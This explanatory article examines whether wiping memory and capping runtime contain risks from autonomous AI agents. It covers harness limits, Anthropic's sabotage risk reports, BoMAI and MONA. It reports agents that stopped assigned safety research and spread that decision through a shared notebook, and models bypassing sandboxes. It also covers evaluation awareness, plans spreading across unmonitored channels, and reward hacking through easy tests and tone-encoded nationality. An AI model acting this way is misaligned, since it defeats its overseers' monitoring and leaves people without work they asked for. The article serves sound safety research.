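# Does limiting memory and runtime contain the safety risks of autonomous AI agents?

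## What does it mean for an AI agent to have no memory and a fixed running time?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions and see their results. Companies and private users run agents that edit code, answer email and manage servers, often with nobody watching each step. Because an agent acts on real systems, a mistake, an attack or a badly chosen goal can do damage directly. Some developers and commentators propose two simple limits on that damage. The first makes the agent stateless between sessions, so that each continuous run begins with nothing carried over from earlier ones. The second is a runtime limit, which ends the session after a fixed amount of time, text, steps or money.

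In practice, both limits depend on the software and machines around the model rather than on the model itself. Two agents described as having no memory and a fixed running time can therefore differ a great deal in what they retain and how long their work continues.

### A coding task from start to stop

*How the agent loop works*, by Claude developer Anthropic, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The harness is an ordinary program between the user and the model that calls the model, runs its tools and enforces limits. It sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to run the tests. The harness runs them, gets three failures and calls the model again with the failures attached. The model then outputs a request to read auth.ts and its test file. On the third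 call, it outputs an edit to auth.ts and a command to run the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth, it outputs a sentence and no tool request, which ends the loop.

Nothing inside the model changed during those four calls. In *Stateless LLMs and memory-mutating agents*, the programmer crowecawcaw describes a language model as a pure function that takes in text, returns text and keeps no history. The harness creates continuity by sending the whole conversation again with each call. Developers who build their own harness must do the same, because the interface for calling Claude is stateless and every request must include the full history, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. A developer can also add replies to that history that the model never produced, and the model has no record of its own to check them against.

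The resent text grows quickly. Anthropic's *Task budgets* works through a three-call security audit in which the first request is about 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the second about 7,800 and the third about 13,000. All of this has to fit in the context window, the text a model can read at once, which is its only working memory within a session. When the window is nearly full, Anthropic's harness replaces older messages with a summary, which may omit instructions from early in the conversation. An agent can therefore lose information during a session as well as between sessions.

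Anthropic is also testing a feature called message threads, in which its servers store the conversation instead of the developer's machine, and the developer sends only new messages. The model itself still stores none of the conversation, and the servers delete a thread within an hour of its last use.

When the auth.ts session ends, the harness stops calling the model, and the next new session starts with an empty history. Almost everything else remains. The edited file and anything the test commands wrote stay on the disk, and any passwords or access keys on the machine still work. If the project has an instruction file called CLAUDE.md, the harness loads it into the next session too. The harness also saves a transcript of the conversation, so a developer who has the session's ID can resume it with the full context.

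External state is anything a session leaves outside the model that can affect a later session or the world. Persistent memory is the part that the harness is designed to store and feed back to the agent in later sessions. In the auth.ts example, the system as a whole keeps nearly everything between calls, although the model keeps nothing.

### Degrees of statelessness

The word "stateless" can describe several arrangements that differ in how much the operator resets between sessions. Each row of the table adds one reset to those above it.

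| What the operator resets | What a later session may still find |
|---|---|
| The context | Memory notes, other files, running processes, working credentials |
| Stored memory | Ordinary files, including any that an earlier session used as notes |
| The disk | Anything an earlier session sent elsewhere, and credentials that still open it |
| The credentials | Text on services that need no credential, and messages from other sessions |
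| Contact with other sessions | Effects already out in the world, such as a changed product or a sent email |

An option in OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal agents, shows how little the first row can mean. OpenClaw's agents wake on a schedule to check whether anything needs attention, and its *Heartbeat* describes a setting that starts each check in a fresh session. This cuts the input from about 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000. But the harness still adds the agent's scratch notes to the prompt, and the agent can rewrite those notes during each check, so it still has a memory without the earlier conversation.

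Clearing the disk depends on somebody replacing the machine. Developers who use Anthropic's *Code execution tool* can reuse a container (an isolated environment for running programs) across requests, and in recent versions of the tool even a Python program's variables can persist when they do. Replacing the disk also doesn't invalidate old credentials, so a copied access key still works from the new machine until somebody revokes it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that its desktop agent Cowork gets a reduced token for each session, which the company can revoke separately from the user's own.

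The last row is probably the hardest to achieve. Two sessions with clean disks and separate credentials may still be able to write to the same outside service, which would let information pass between them. Operators can also implement the rows out of order, for example by replacing the credentials every hour but never clearing the disk.

### Counting the running time

A runtime limit can cap clock time, tokens, steps or money. The testing software *inspect ai*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has settings for all four.

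An agent's time limit can count all the time that passes or only the time the agent spends working. GitHub's *Sandbox Configuration* limits the total time of the whole agent job, to 20 minutes by default and six hours at most. Docker, which makes software for running programs in containers, counts only working time. According to Docker's *Budget*, a limit on total time could run out while the user was away. An example in UK AISI's *Setting Limits* uses both methods, with ten minutes of working time and a 30-minute limit on total time as a backstop. The backstop matters because, according to UK AISI's *inspect ai.util*, the working-time counter pauses during any wait and so misses work done in parallel.

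A token limit caps the text that the model reads and writes. A step limit caps the round trips through the loop. A limit of two would have stopped the auth.ts session after it read the files and before it edited anything. A money limit caps spending on model calls, but it counts only the calls that the harness can price. In Docker's system, a model with no listed price adds nothing to the total, so an agent running on a private model could spend indefinitely under a 50-cent cap, although the software shows a warning.

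None of these units can substitute for the others. For example, an agent can use a single step to start a shell command that runs all night. The command uses no tokens and adds nothing to the model bill, so only a time limit that applies to the command itself will stop it.

### Who enforces the limit

As a safety measure, the weakest limit is one the model must enforce itself, because it works only if the model complies. Anthropic's task budgets, for example, put a running countdown of tokens into the model's input. This helps the model finish its work in an orderly way, but Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap". If the budget is plainly too small, the model may decline the task or stop early.

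A harness can enforce a limit more firmly, though with gaps. Docker's harness checks the budget only between turns, so a command already in progress keeps running past the limit. The budget also starts over with each new session, and when a user resumes an old conversation after the server restarts. Anthropic's harness can cap the number of steps and the money spent, but by default it caps neither.

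The firmest limits come from the platform that hosts the agent, because it can destroy the agent's machine whatever the harness is doing. The cloud company CoreWeave requires developers to choose a lifetime for each sandbox, the isolated machine on which the agent runs. When the lifetime expires, the platform terminates the sandbox at once and discards its files. Without such a limit, a sandbox can keep running after the script that created it has ended, so stopping the script may not stop the agent.

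Many agents can also start helper agents and give them part of the job. If each helper had its own budget, an agent could multiply its total budget by starting more of them. Docker prevents this by making all the agents in a run draw on one shared budget. Anthropic's spending cap also counts what helpers spend, and when the total reaches the cap, the harness stops any helpers still running in the background.

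### What OpenClaw's timeouts leave running

The default time limit in OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, for example, is 48 hours for each attempt with one model. If an attempt times out and the user has configured a fallback model, the fallback gets its own 48 hours, so a run with two fallbacks could last about six days. Setting the limit to zero removes it. The command that waits for an agent's result has a separate 30-second timeout, which ends the wait but doesn't stop the agent.

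Helper agents have no time limit at all unless the operator sets one, according to OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*.

Limits on background processes are even looser. An ordinary shell command has a default limit of 30 minutes, but OpenClaw's *Background exec and process tool* lets an agent start a command as an independent service, which has no built-in timeout and keeps running when the agent's turn ends. Resetting or deleting the session stops these services, but not processes that the agent marked as durable, which are meant to survive restarts. On macOS, OpenClaw cannot track a program that detaches itself from its process group, and the program keeps running even after OpenClaw shuts down.

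A task with a short time limit can lead to a turn with a much longer one. Unless the user has set a general timeout, OpenClaw stops a scheduled check after ten minutes at most. But if the agent starts a background command during the check, OpenClaw by default gives it a new turn to deal with the result when the command finishes. That turn falls under the 48-hour limit.

There are sensible reasons for most of this. For example, a test server is of little use if it shuts down whenever the agent finishes a reply. Operators can also set tighter timeouts for most of these cases. Still, the 48-hour limit does not cover the fallbacks, helpers and background services that the agent starts.

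### Two ends of current practice

Anthropic's chat product claude.ai is near the strict end of this range when it runs code. The code runs on the company's servers, in a container that lasts for one session, with no persistent workspace and no access to the user's own files. Anthropic says this design keeps the possible damage minimal but also tightly limits what Claude can do there.

The personal agents of 2026 are at the other end of the range. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos*, ran a group of OpenClaw agents around the clock for two weeks in February 2026. Each agent had its own virtual machine with a 20-gigabyte disk that persisted throughout. It could edit its long-term memory file, its daily logs and the files that held its operating instructions. A scheduler woke it every 30 minutes, and it could schedule further jobs for particular times. But Shapira and colleagues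 found that the agents rarely used the scheduling to pursue a task independently and usually went back to their human operators for detailed instructions. The study used an early version of the software, and it would be risky to assume that later models will behave the same way.

Agents in use seem increasingly persistent. Anthropic reports that a growing share of an agent's context survives from one session to the next, through product memory, instruction files, shared folders and the saved state of scheduled agents.

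### Containment claims

"No memory and a time limit" can describe too many arrangements to support a conclusion about safety. A containment claim is a statement that named limits keep a named harm below a stated level in a stated setting. Suppose the agent that repaired auth.ts fixes failing tests in the company's own code. It gets a new container and a new credential for each session, and the platform destroys the container and every process in it after 20 minutes. A well-formed claim might be that, under these conditions, the agent will alter a repository other than the assigned one in fewer than one in 10,000 sessions. This claim may be false, but it is specific enough to test.

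It is vague to say that an agent is stateless and stops after an hour, so it cannot do lasting damage. That doesn't specify whether the disk and the credentials are removed along with the context, whether the hour limit also covers helpers and background commands, or what counts as damage. The description could fit both a container that the platform destroys with everything in it and an OpenClaw agent that starts each check with an empty history while a service from last week is still running.

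## Why would forgetting and a deadline make an agent safer?

The argument for limiting an agent's memory and runtime has five premises. Some concern what the agent can know from one session to the next, and others concern how long it can act. Each premise depends on conditions that are easy to overlook, and one can hold where another fails.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Security engineers were replacing healthy servers on a schedule long before today's AI agents existed. An intruder who breaks into a server usually tries to stay there. If engineers rebuild the server from a clean copy every night, the intruder has to break in again each day, and each attempt gives them another chance to notice. The rebuild removes the intruder even if nobody has detected the break-in. The same reasoning applies to stolen passwords and keys. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk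 report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, users of highly privileged accounts at the company must log in again every hour, which reduces how long stolen credentials are useful.

Drexler (2019) brought a related idea into the debate about advanced AI in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He objected that studies of the subject typically pictured a single rational agent, an abstraction first developed as an idealized model of human decision makers, and proposed thinking of AI as a collection of services instead. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference page on an online forum, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time, whereas an agent carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period. A system that translates one document and then stops would be a service, however good the translation. Drexler's proposal allowed that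 dangerous agents could still appear alongside the services.

Microsoft applied both limits to its new Bing chatbot in February 2023, after it had produced hostile and strange replies in long conversations. The company capped each conversation at five turns, with 50 turns a day in total. After the fifth turn, the user had to clear the conversation and start again. Microsoft said very long conversations could confuse the model.

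The Bing cap then came up in a forum exchange about whether deployed AI systems would avoid accumulating state. One participant argued that large companies had converged on stateless software because it is more reliable and easier to test, and that AI products would follow. A system could still resume a conversation, but only from a text record that people could read. The participant also thought such a system would have little reason to seek power, since a different copy would probably be running by the time any advantage arrived. The other participant was about 75% persuaded, but expected the appeal of personal assistants that remember their users to push companies toward systems that keep state. The always-on personal agents of 2026 suggest this doubt was justified.

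### A plan that spans sessions needs something to carry it

Forgetting makes slow sabotage and coordination between agents harder. Suppose an agent starts to weaken a company's software in small steps over a month. If no memory carries over between sessions, the agent can't recall on Tuesday what it did on Monday. It can't build on a half-finished backdoor unless it happens to find it, and it can't keep its explanations consistent with earlier ones.

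Anthropic calculates how large this handicap could be. Suppose there are *n* good opportunities for an attack, each in a separate session, and exactly one attack is ideal because more would increase the chance of detection. Sessions that share no information can each attack with some probability *p*, so the chance of exactly one attack is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). This is highest when *p* = 1/*n*, where it equals (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1). The best possible chance is about 44% with three opportunities and falls to about 37% with very many, so in most cases there would be either no attack or more than one.

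That is still a high chance if the attack is serious. The calculation also counts a second attack as a failure, even if the first has already done irreversible damage. The handicap disappears if one session can leave a mark that later sessions recognize, so the premise holds only if the operator controls external state as well as the model's context.

Copies of the same model, given similar information, might also get around forgetting by each working out the same plan from scratch. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 concludes that the model is probably too weak at reasoning without visible text to "frequently and consistently rederive a complex plan for sabotage" without being easily detected. A more capable model could lack that weakness and still forget everything between sessions.

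Some sabotage needs no shared plan. The same report considers a model that deliberately does poor work on safety research whenever an easy chance arises. Each bad action could be simple, though the model would have to take many of them to cause a catastrophe. A session could contribute without knowing about any other session, because forgetting does not by itself remove a motive that training has put into every copy of the model.

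### Less time leaves less room for damage

The simplest reason to limit runtime is that it limits how much an agent can do. If harm builds up at a rate of at most *r*, a session of length *T* can cause at most *r* × *T*. This bound applies most directly to repeated accidents and runaway costs, such as when an agent keeps buying computing time because it misread an error message.

A refund policy in *Agent Safety is a Box*, a post by Amazon Web Services engineer Brooker, shows where a value for *r* could come from. The policy lets a customer-service agent issue refunds only below $500 each, and software outside the agent checks every request. If the refund system can process one request per second, a 20-minute session could pay out almost $600,000 and a one-hour session almost $1.8 million. Shortening the session reduces the maximum loss in proportion, but that maximum can be calculated only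 because each refund is capped.

Many harms have no such cap. An agent can delete a database with one command or publish a secret in one message, and a time limit helps only if it ends the session first. Harm can also continue after the session ends, for example if the agent has installed faulty code in a product. Three consecutive 20-minute sessions allow as much activity as a one-hour session, so the operator also has to limit how often sessions start.

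A deadline can do more against harms that require a long sequence of steps. If an attack takes the agent two hours and every session lasts 20 minutes, the attack has to span several sessions, and erasing the agent's memory between them makes it harder to continue. But a time limit based on one model's speed may be too long if the next model is faster.

### A reset removes whatever misled the session

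An attacker might hide instructions in a web page or email, hoping the agent will treat them as its user's wishes. Once the agent reads them, they stay in the conversation and can affect every later step of that session, but a new session starts without them. The same applies to the agent's own mistaken beliefs. It might decide early on that a live database is a test copy and act on that belief for hours, but a new session would start without it.

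A reset may also help with what Anthropic calls context-dependent misalignment, in which a model takes on a dangerous goal in a narrow set of situations and would neither pursue nor hide it in others. If an unusual document triggered the goal, removing the document should remove the goal too.

All of this works only if the cause is in the material the operator clears. A reset won't remove a tendency the model learned in training, or planted text that an earlier session saved to a file. It may also fail if the planted text is still at its source. If the hidden instructions are in an unread email and the agent's job is to process the inbox, the next session will read them too. Security engineers face the same problem when they rebuild a server without fixing the flaw that let the intruder in.

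A reset only prevents what an agent would have done next. If a hijacked agent sends out a customer list in its second minute, a reset in its twentieth comes too late to stop the leak.

### Every session starts from a condition that somebody tested

Developers usually test a model before release, and many tests begin with an empty history. An agent with six months of notes starts each session in a state nobody has tested, and the number of such states is practically unlimited. If every session starts fresh, test results should be a better guide to later behavior. Unlike the other premises, this one concerns the chance of discovering a danger in advance, whether a tendency to have accidents or to sabotage.

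A runtime limit strengthens this premise because testers can observe sessions of the full permitted length. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's alignment (roughly, whether the model acts as its developers intend) before using it more widely inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, long-running, networked runs were hard to test in such a short period, and the most concerning behaviors emerged only in later use. In 24 hours, one machine can complete 72 full sessions of 20 minutes, and adding machines increases that number, but a week-long run can't be completed in that time however many machines are used.

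But two sessions that both start fresh can still differ. A deployed agent may get tasks, files and tools that the testers never tried. Its safeguards may differ too. In an assessment of its 2026 cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic notes that models in cybersecurity tests normally run without the protections the released versions have. Testers may also be mistaken about their own setup. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that one of Anthropic's evaluations gave models unintended internet access, which the company found only in a later review.

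The model also has to behave in the test as it would in real use. METR (2026), an outside group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly on this point. It saw a risk that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, had weakened the alignment assessment's results. Clearing the model's memory would not solve this, because the test itself can contain clues that it is a test.

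### An outside stop doesn't need the agent's cooperation

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks AI systems by how much control people hand over. In a simple tool-using system, people still decide which functions run. In a multi-step agent, the model's output also determines whether the agent takes another step. An external deadline takes part of that decision away from the model. This can help limit runaway costs and stop a hijacked or misaligned agent that would otherwise keep going.

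This premise depends less than the others on what the model is like. Brooker argues that safety measures inside an agent face a difficult trade-off, because the flexibility people want from agents also makes their behavior hard to guarantee, whereas a rule outside the agent can be exact. Brooker writes about control over tools, but the reasoning applies equally to a timer that ends a session regardless of the model's output.

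A time limit works only if the agent can't change the timer or the machinery behind it, start new sessions, or move its work to another computer. At Mitchell and colleagues' highest level of autonomy, a system creates and runs new code, which may keep running after the model has stopped. The barriers around an agent can also be weak. For its most autonomous internal uses, Anthropic relies on either isolated environments or software that blocks risky actions, and it thought Mythos Preview could probably bypass at least one of the two. The model had already bypassed earlier versions of these safeguards, though for harmless purposes.

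A forced stop can cause damage, for example by leaving a database half converted. But it also gives people a regular opportunity to decide whether the agent should continue, similar to the "recurrent authorization" that the Institute for Security and Technology recommends. Operators lose this benefit if they set every session to restart automatically.

### How Anthropic's risk reports use the argument

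Anthropic's risk reports of 2025 and 2026 contain several versions of these premises. The earliest is in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, where Anthropic (2025) judged the model unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those "requiring more than tens of minutes of autonomous action". It also thought the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable across interactions. This evidence strongly reassured the company about harms that would require long, reliable and hidden execution, but less so about harms that a single action could cause.

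Opus 4's limited abilities in effect restricted how long it could work on its own, even without a set runtime limit. Newer models can work for longer. By April 2026, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days. An operator who wants the same reassurance now has to set a runtime limit.

The February 2026 report on Opus 4.6 comes closest to arguing that forgetting makes an agent safer. In it, Anthropic considers a coding agent that encounters information which triggers a dangerous goal. Anthropic thinks the agent is very unlikely to already have the means to cause a catastrophe "within a single context window". The agent could try to spread the goal to other sessions through code, internal messages or users' social media posts, but automatic monitors or employees watch these plain-text channels.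 If the information reached hundreds of sessions over a few days, somebody would probably notice. Anthropic expects most routes to catastrophe to take at least a few days to become irreversible, so there would probably be time to stop the spread.

Anthropic's claim also covers sessions that run longer than one context window, because Anthropic counts the harness's summary of old messages among the ways a plan might spread.

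The report cites a similar limit in discussing whether Opus 4.6 could poison the training data of later models. Poisoning it would take much more data than the model can produce in a single transcript, so one isolated episode of misalignment would not be enough unless the model found another route, such as planting harmful instructions in a widely used internal tool.

Neither claim means that an agent is safe because it forgets. The first depends heavily on people or monitors reading the channels between sessions, and the report acknowledges gaps in that oversight. One automatic monitor covered at least a 10% sample of prompts from most internal users, and Anthropic had not tested its monitors end to end. For outside customers, it had no sabotage monitoring beyond ordinary ways of reporting problems. In its full review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions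 was very low but not negligible. However, it found several supporting claims weak without further analysis, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Two months later, the report on Mythos Preview repeated most of the passage about spreading plans but left out the sentence about a single context window. Anthropic added that models might discover unmonitored channels, or that plans could spread between agents on the open internet. It considered these risks low, partly because few outside customers had access to the model. But it also wrote that limits on what the model could reach and do were not enough on their own to rule out any of its six risk pathways.

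In August 2026, Anthropic raised its overall risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). According to thezvi, much of the August report's case depends on the claim that the models have limited ability to act covertly.

The August report also disclosed a small case of behavior spreading between agents. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) recounts that an agent doing safety research decided to stop looking for new ways to elicit misbehavior from models and recorded the decision in a shared notebook. Other agents followed it. Their objection was arguably reasonable, and the notebook was in plain text, but nobody noticed for three days. That is uncomfortably close to the few days Anthropic had expected to have for stopping a dangerous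 plan.

### Which limit addresses which risk

The table assumes that the operator enforces both limits from outside the agent.

| Risk | No memory between sessions | Runtime limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Stops a mistaken belief from affecting later sessions, if the agent did not save it | Reduces repeated or gradual damage, but may come too late for a single destructive command |
| Hijacking by planted text | Ends the hijacking if the text was only in the context and the next session doesn't read it again | Shortens the time the attacker can use the agent |
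| Slow sabotage | Hinders plans that need a record of earlier steps, but not simple bad work that each session can do alone | Forces a long plan to cross resets, where it may fail |
| Coordination between agents | Removes shared history, but agents can still exchange messages through outside services | Shortens each agent's part, but a later session can pick up the messages |
| Runaway cost | Gives little protection, and may add cost if the agent repeats work | Gives strong protection if one cap covers all helpers, background jobs and restarts |

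## Would an agent rewarded only within one session plan beyond it?

A runtime limit determines when an agent has to stop, but what the agent tries to achieve depends mostly on its training. Suppose a developer trains an agent on projects that last for weeks and rewards it for the final result, and a customer then runs it in 20-minute sessions. The agent can do less in each session, but it may still favor actions that produce results a week later, such as building a tool for later sessions to use.

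A developer can instead shorten the agent's planning horizon in training by rewarding it only for what happens within one session. If this works, the agent would ignore what happens next week even if nobody stopped the session after 20 minutes. Most research on this idea concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned the most. Researchers call a session an episode, and call an agent myopic if it pursues only near-term reward.

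Myopia is also different from forgetting. *IID vs Myopia*, a post on LessWrong, defines a learner's horizon by how much weight each decision gives to each reward. An agent that is myopic about episodes gives full weight to rewards in the current episode and none to those in any other. The definition doesn't mention memory, so an agent could remember every past episode and care only about the current one, or remember nothing and still act for the sake of later ones. The post calls an agent that has no memory but looks ahead "somewhat more exotic", but a language model that starts each session with an empty context could easily be one.

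### A sealed room with the operator inside

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed an agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) and proved that, under certain assumptions, it eventually has no reason to seek power in the outside world. They were concerned that a very capable agent trained to maximize long-run reward would do best by taking control of whatever supplies the reward and stopping anybody from interfering. Nobody could run this theoretical design, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

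BoMAI's computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step of an episode, BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize total reward for the current episode alone. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn nothing. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, so that BoMAI can learn from them. These episodes become rarer over time, and BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

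Suppose BoMAI figures out that it could gain control of a bank by persuading the operator to send a certain email. The operator can't send it without leaving the room, and by then every reward for the episode is fixed. The plan therefore can't increase BoMAI's reward, however likely it is to succeed.

The argument depends on both the short horizon and the sealed room. If the room were not sealed, BoMAI could use the first ten minutes of an hour-long episode to hire somebody to break into its computer and set the reward to the maximum for the other fifty. Even a myopic agent would have a reason to do this, because it would increase the current episode's reward. If the room were sealed but BoMAI also valued rewards in later episodes, it could persuade the operator to do something after leaving that would increase those rewards.

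The memory and runtime limits placed on deployed agents contribute little to BoMAI's safety. BoMAI remembers all its earlier episodes and uses them to predict what will happen next. It has a time limit, but Cohen and colleagues included it only so that an episode could not last forever. An ordinary coding agent with internet access is closer to BoMAI without its box. Even if its reward ends with the session, it can affect the outside world during the session.

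BoMAI also has to learn how its world works. It might come to believe that its reward is the number the operator enters, or the number stored in a particular cell of the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit all the evidence. But if BoMAI held the second belief, it might see a benefit in tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the cell.

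To rule this out, the design favors models of the world that need little memory to predict events during an episode. A model that needs *ℓ* memory cells starts with a weight proportional to *β*^*ℓ*, where *β* is between 0 and 1. Tracking the outside world as well as the room should take more cells than tracking the room alone, so a small *β* favors models in which the outside world stands still until the door opens. Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode caused. Their safety theorem is that, as *β* approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI uses only benign models from some episode onward approaches 1.

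The theorem assumes that the true world is among the models BoMAI considers, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. The memory assumption is probably the hardest to check. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues compared successful agents in ten simple simulated environments and found that larger environments tended to need larger neural networks. The most compact network for an environment described by two numbers had a layer 20 units wide, while the most compact for one described by 24 numbers had a layer 1,600 units wide. These results give the assumption modest support, since it concerns models of the whole world and the environments tested were simple.

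The theorem also doesn't bound how many episodes pass before BoMAI settles on benign models. For that period, there is only an informal argument that BoMAI would quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards. The theorem doesn't guarantee that BoMAI will be honest with the operator either, since a convincing wrong answer can earn as much reward as a correct one.

The proposal requires a tightly sealed room. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum and two concrete shells, and explosives destroy everything if the air pressure between the layers rises. A container that a cloud platform deletes after 20 minutes is not sealed in this sense if the agent could use the network before then.

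### An investment across two episodes

BoMAI chooses its actions by calculating the current episode's reward. Real training instead changes a model repeatedly and keeps the versions that score well. Whether the resulting model is myopic depends on how the developer scores those versions.

Suppose an action lowers reward by 1 in the current episode and raises it by 10 in the next. An example is writing a useful note, which takes time now but saves much more later. A learner judged on each episode separately compares −1 with 0 and doesn't take the action. It faces the same choice in the next episode, where even if an earlier action has just added 10, repeating it would reduce that episode's reward to 9. Training on each episode's own reward therefore pushes the learner toward never taking the action.

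Suppose the developer runs two lineages of learners for two episodes and keeps the one with the higher total reward. One lineage always invests and the other never does. If each lineage stays in its own environment, the investing lineage earns −1 in the first episode and 10 − 1 = 9 in the second, for a total of 8, while the other earns 0. The developer therefore keeps the investing lineage, although each investment reduced the reward for the episode in which it was made. The developer would make the same choice by comparing only the second episode, where the rewards are 9 and 0.

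The result depends on who receives the 10:

| What happens between the episodes | Total if the lineage always invests | Total if it never invests |
|---|---|---|
| Each lineage keeps its environment | 8 | 0 |
| The two lineages swap environments | −2 | 10 |
| The developer wipes both environments | −2 | 0 |

If the lineages swap, the investor gives up 1 in each episode and its rival gets the 10. If the developer wipes the environments, neither lineage gets it. A wipe during training can therefore affect what an agent learns to pursue, while one that starts only at deployment comes after that learning.

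### How selection can undo a short horizon

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this effect in very small environments. In one, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward depended on its current and previous choices. Cooperating lowered the current reward by half a point and raised the next one by a full point. An agent that always cooperated would earn 0 per step, and one that always defected would earn −½. The training algorithm considered only the current reward, so a myopic agent should defect.

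With ordinary training, the agents almost never cooperated with their future selves. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The rewards stayed the same, but the agents now often learned to cooperate, especially when the population was large and the replacements were frequent.

This happened even when selection used only one step of reward. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so its current reward includes the benefit of that earlier choice. If it switches to defecting, it earns ½ once and then drops to −½, below the 0 that steady cooperators earn. The same correlation lets the investing lineage win 9 to 0 when the developer looks only at the second episode, so selection can favor investment without adding up rewards over time.

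Krueger and colleagues also found the effect even without selection between learners, using Q-learning, a common method that estimates the reward each action brings. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent settled into cooperating most of the time, and in some much longer runs it was still cooperating after 50,000 steps. Without particular starting conditions, however, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a learner with a horizon of one step can fail to be myopic, but not how often to expect this elsewhere.

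Their remedy was to rotate the learners through different copies of the environment (second row of the table). This brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary training in most cases, and in Q-learning, cooperation was no longer the main behavior. With ten learners and selection at every step, though, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy failed in a more realistic test, a simulated news service. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Selecting the most accurate of 20 recommenders every ten steps made predictions improve faster, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with selection caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it. The simulation was crude, and any recommender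 would have caused some change, but selecting for accuracy alone still favored systems that made their users easier to predict.

AI companies also select across sessions, for example if they compare several versions of a model over a month of use and release the one that keeps the most customers. They compare far fewer candidates than population-based training does, and it is unclear whether this selection is strong enough to produce the same effect. Training could produce it more directly if sessions can write to a place that other sessions read. OpenAI found in 2026 that training had reinforced communication its agents had improvised.

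### Rewarding steps before their results are known

A short horizon could make an agent useless for long projects, since each session of a month-long project may produce nothing valuable by itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a way around this in *MONA* and tested it on language models at Google DeepMind. They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score through a series of steps that its designers would not want, and at least two of the steps work only in combination.

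Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected to follow. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, chooses the action *a* in situation *s* that maximizes

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to judge whether the step looks promising, without seeing how it turned out. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only through steps that made sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current situation, reward and approval, but not any later ones. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them.

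In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, then poor code that passed them. MONA used exactly the same rewards and differed only in preventing the reward for the code from influencing how the model wrote the tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code, judged by separate tests it never saw.

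Another experiment used invented loan applications, in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow did so 70% of the time. The model had to rewrite each application without the nationality, then decide from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, which the monitor almost never detected. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then rejected the English applicant. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and its decisions didn't change when the researchers changed the applicant's nationality.

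In the third experiment, a simple grid game, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera watched the hole and ended the game when a box went in. Agents with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in, but a fully myopic agent didn't.

The protection failed when approval depended on results. In a variation of the loan experiment, the researchers had a second, unchanging model make the decision from the rewritten text, and used the outcome as the approval for the rewrite. The agent had no future reward to plan for, but its immediate reward depended on the second model's decision, so it soon learned to signal nationality to that model through the tone of the text.

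This creates an awkward choice for developers, because real results are often the best available evidence that a step was useful. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduced the grid game, examines how far approval can depend on results. As approval depends more on results, the protection may weaken until the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

MONA also doesn't prevent a hack that fits into a single step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step too small for the agent to do unacceptable damage within it. If a developer treated a whole session as one step, the training would remove the incentive to set up later sessions but leave all incentives within the session in place.

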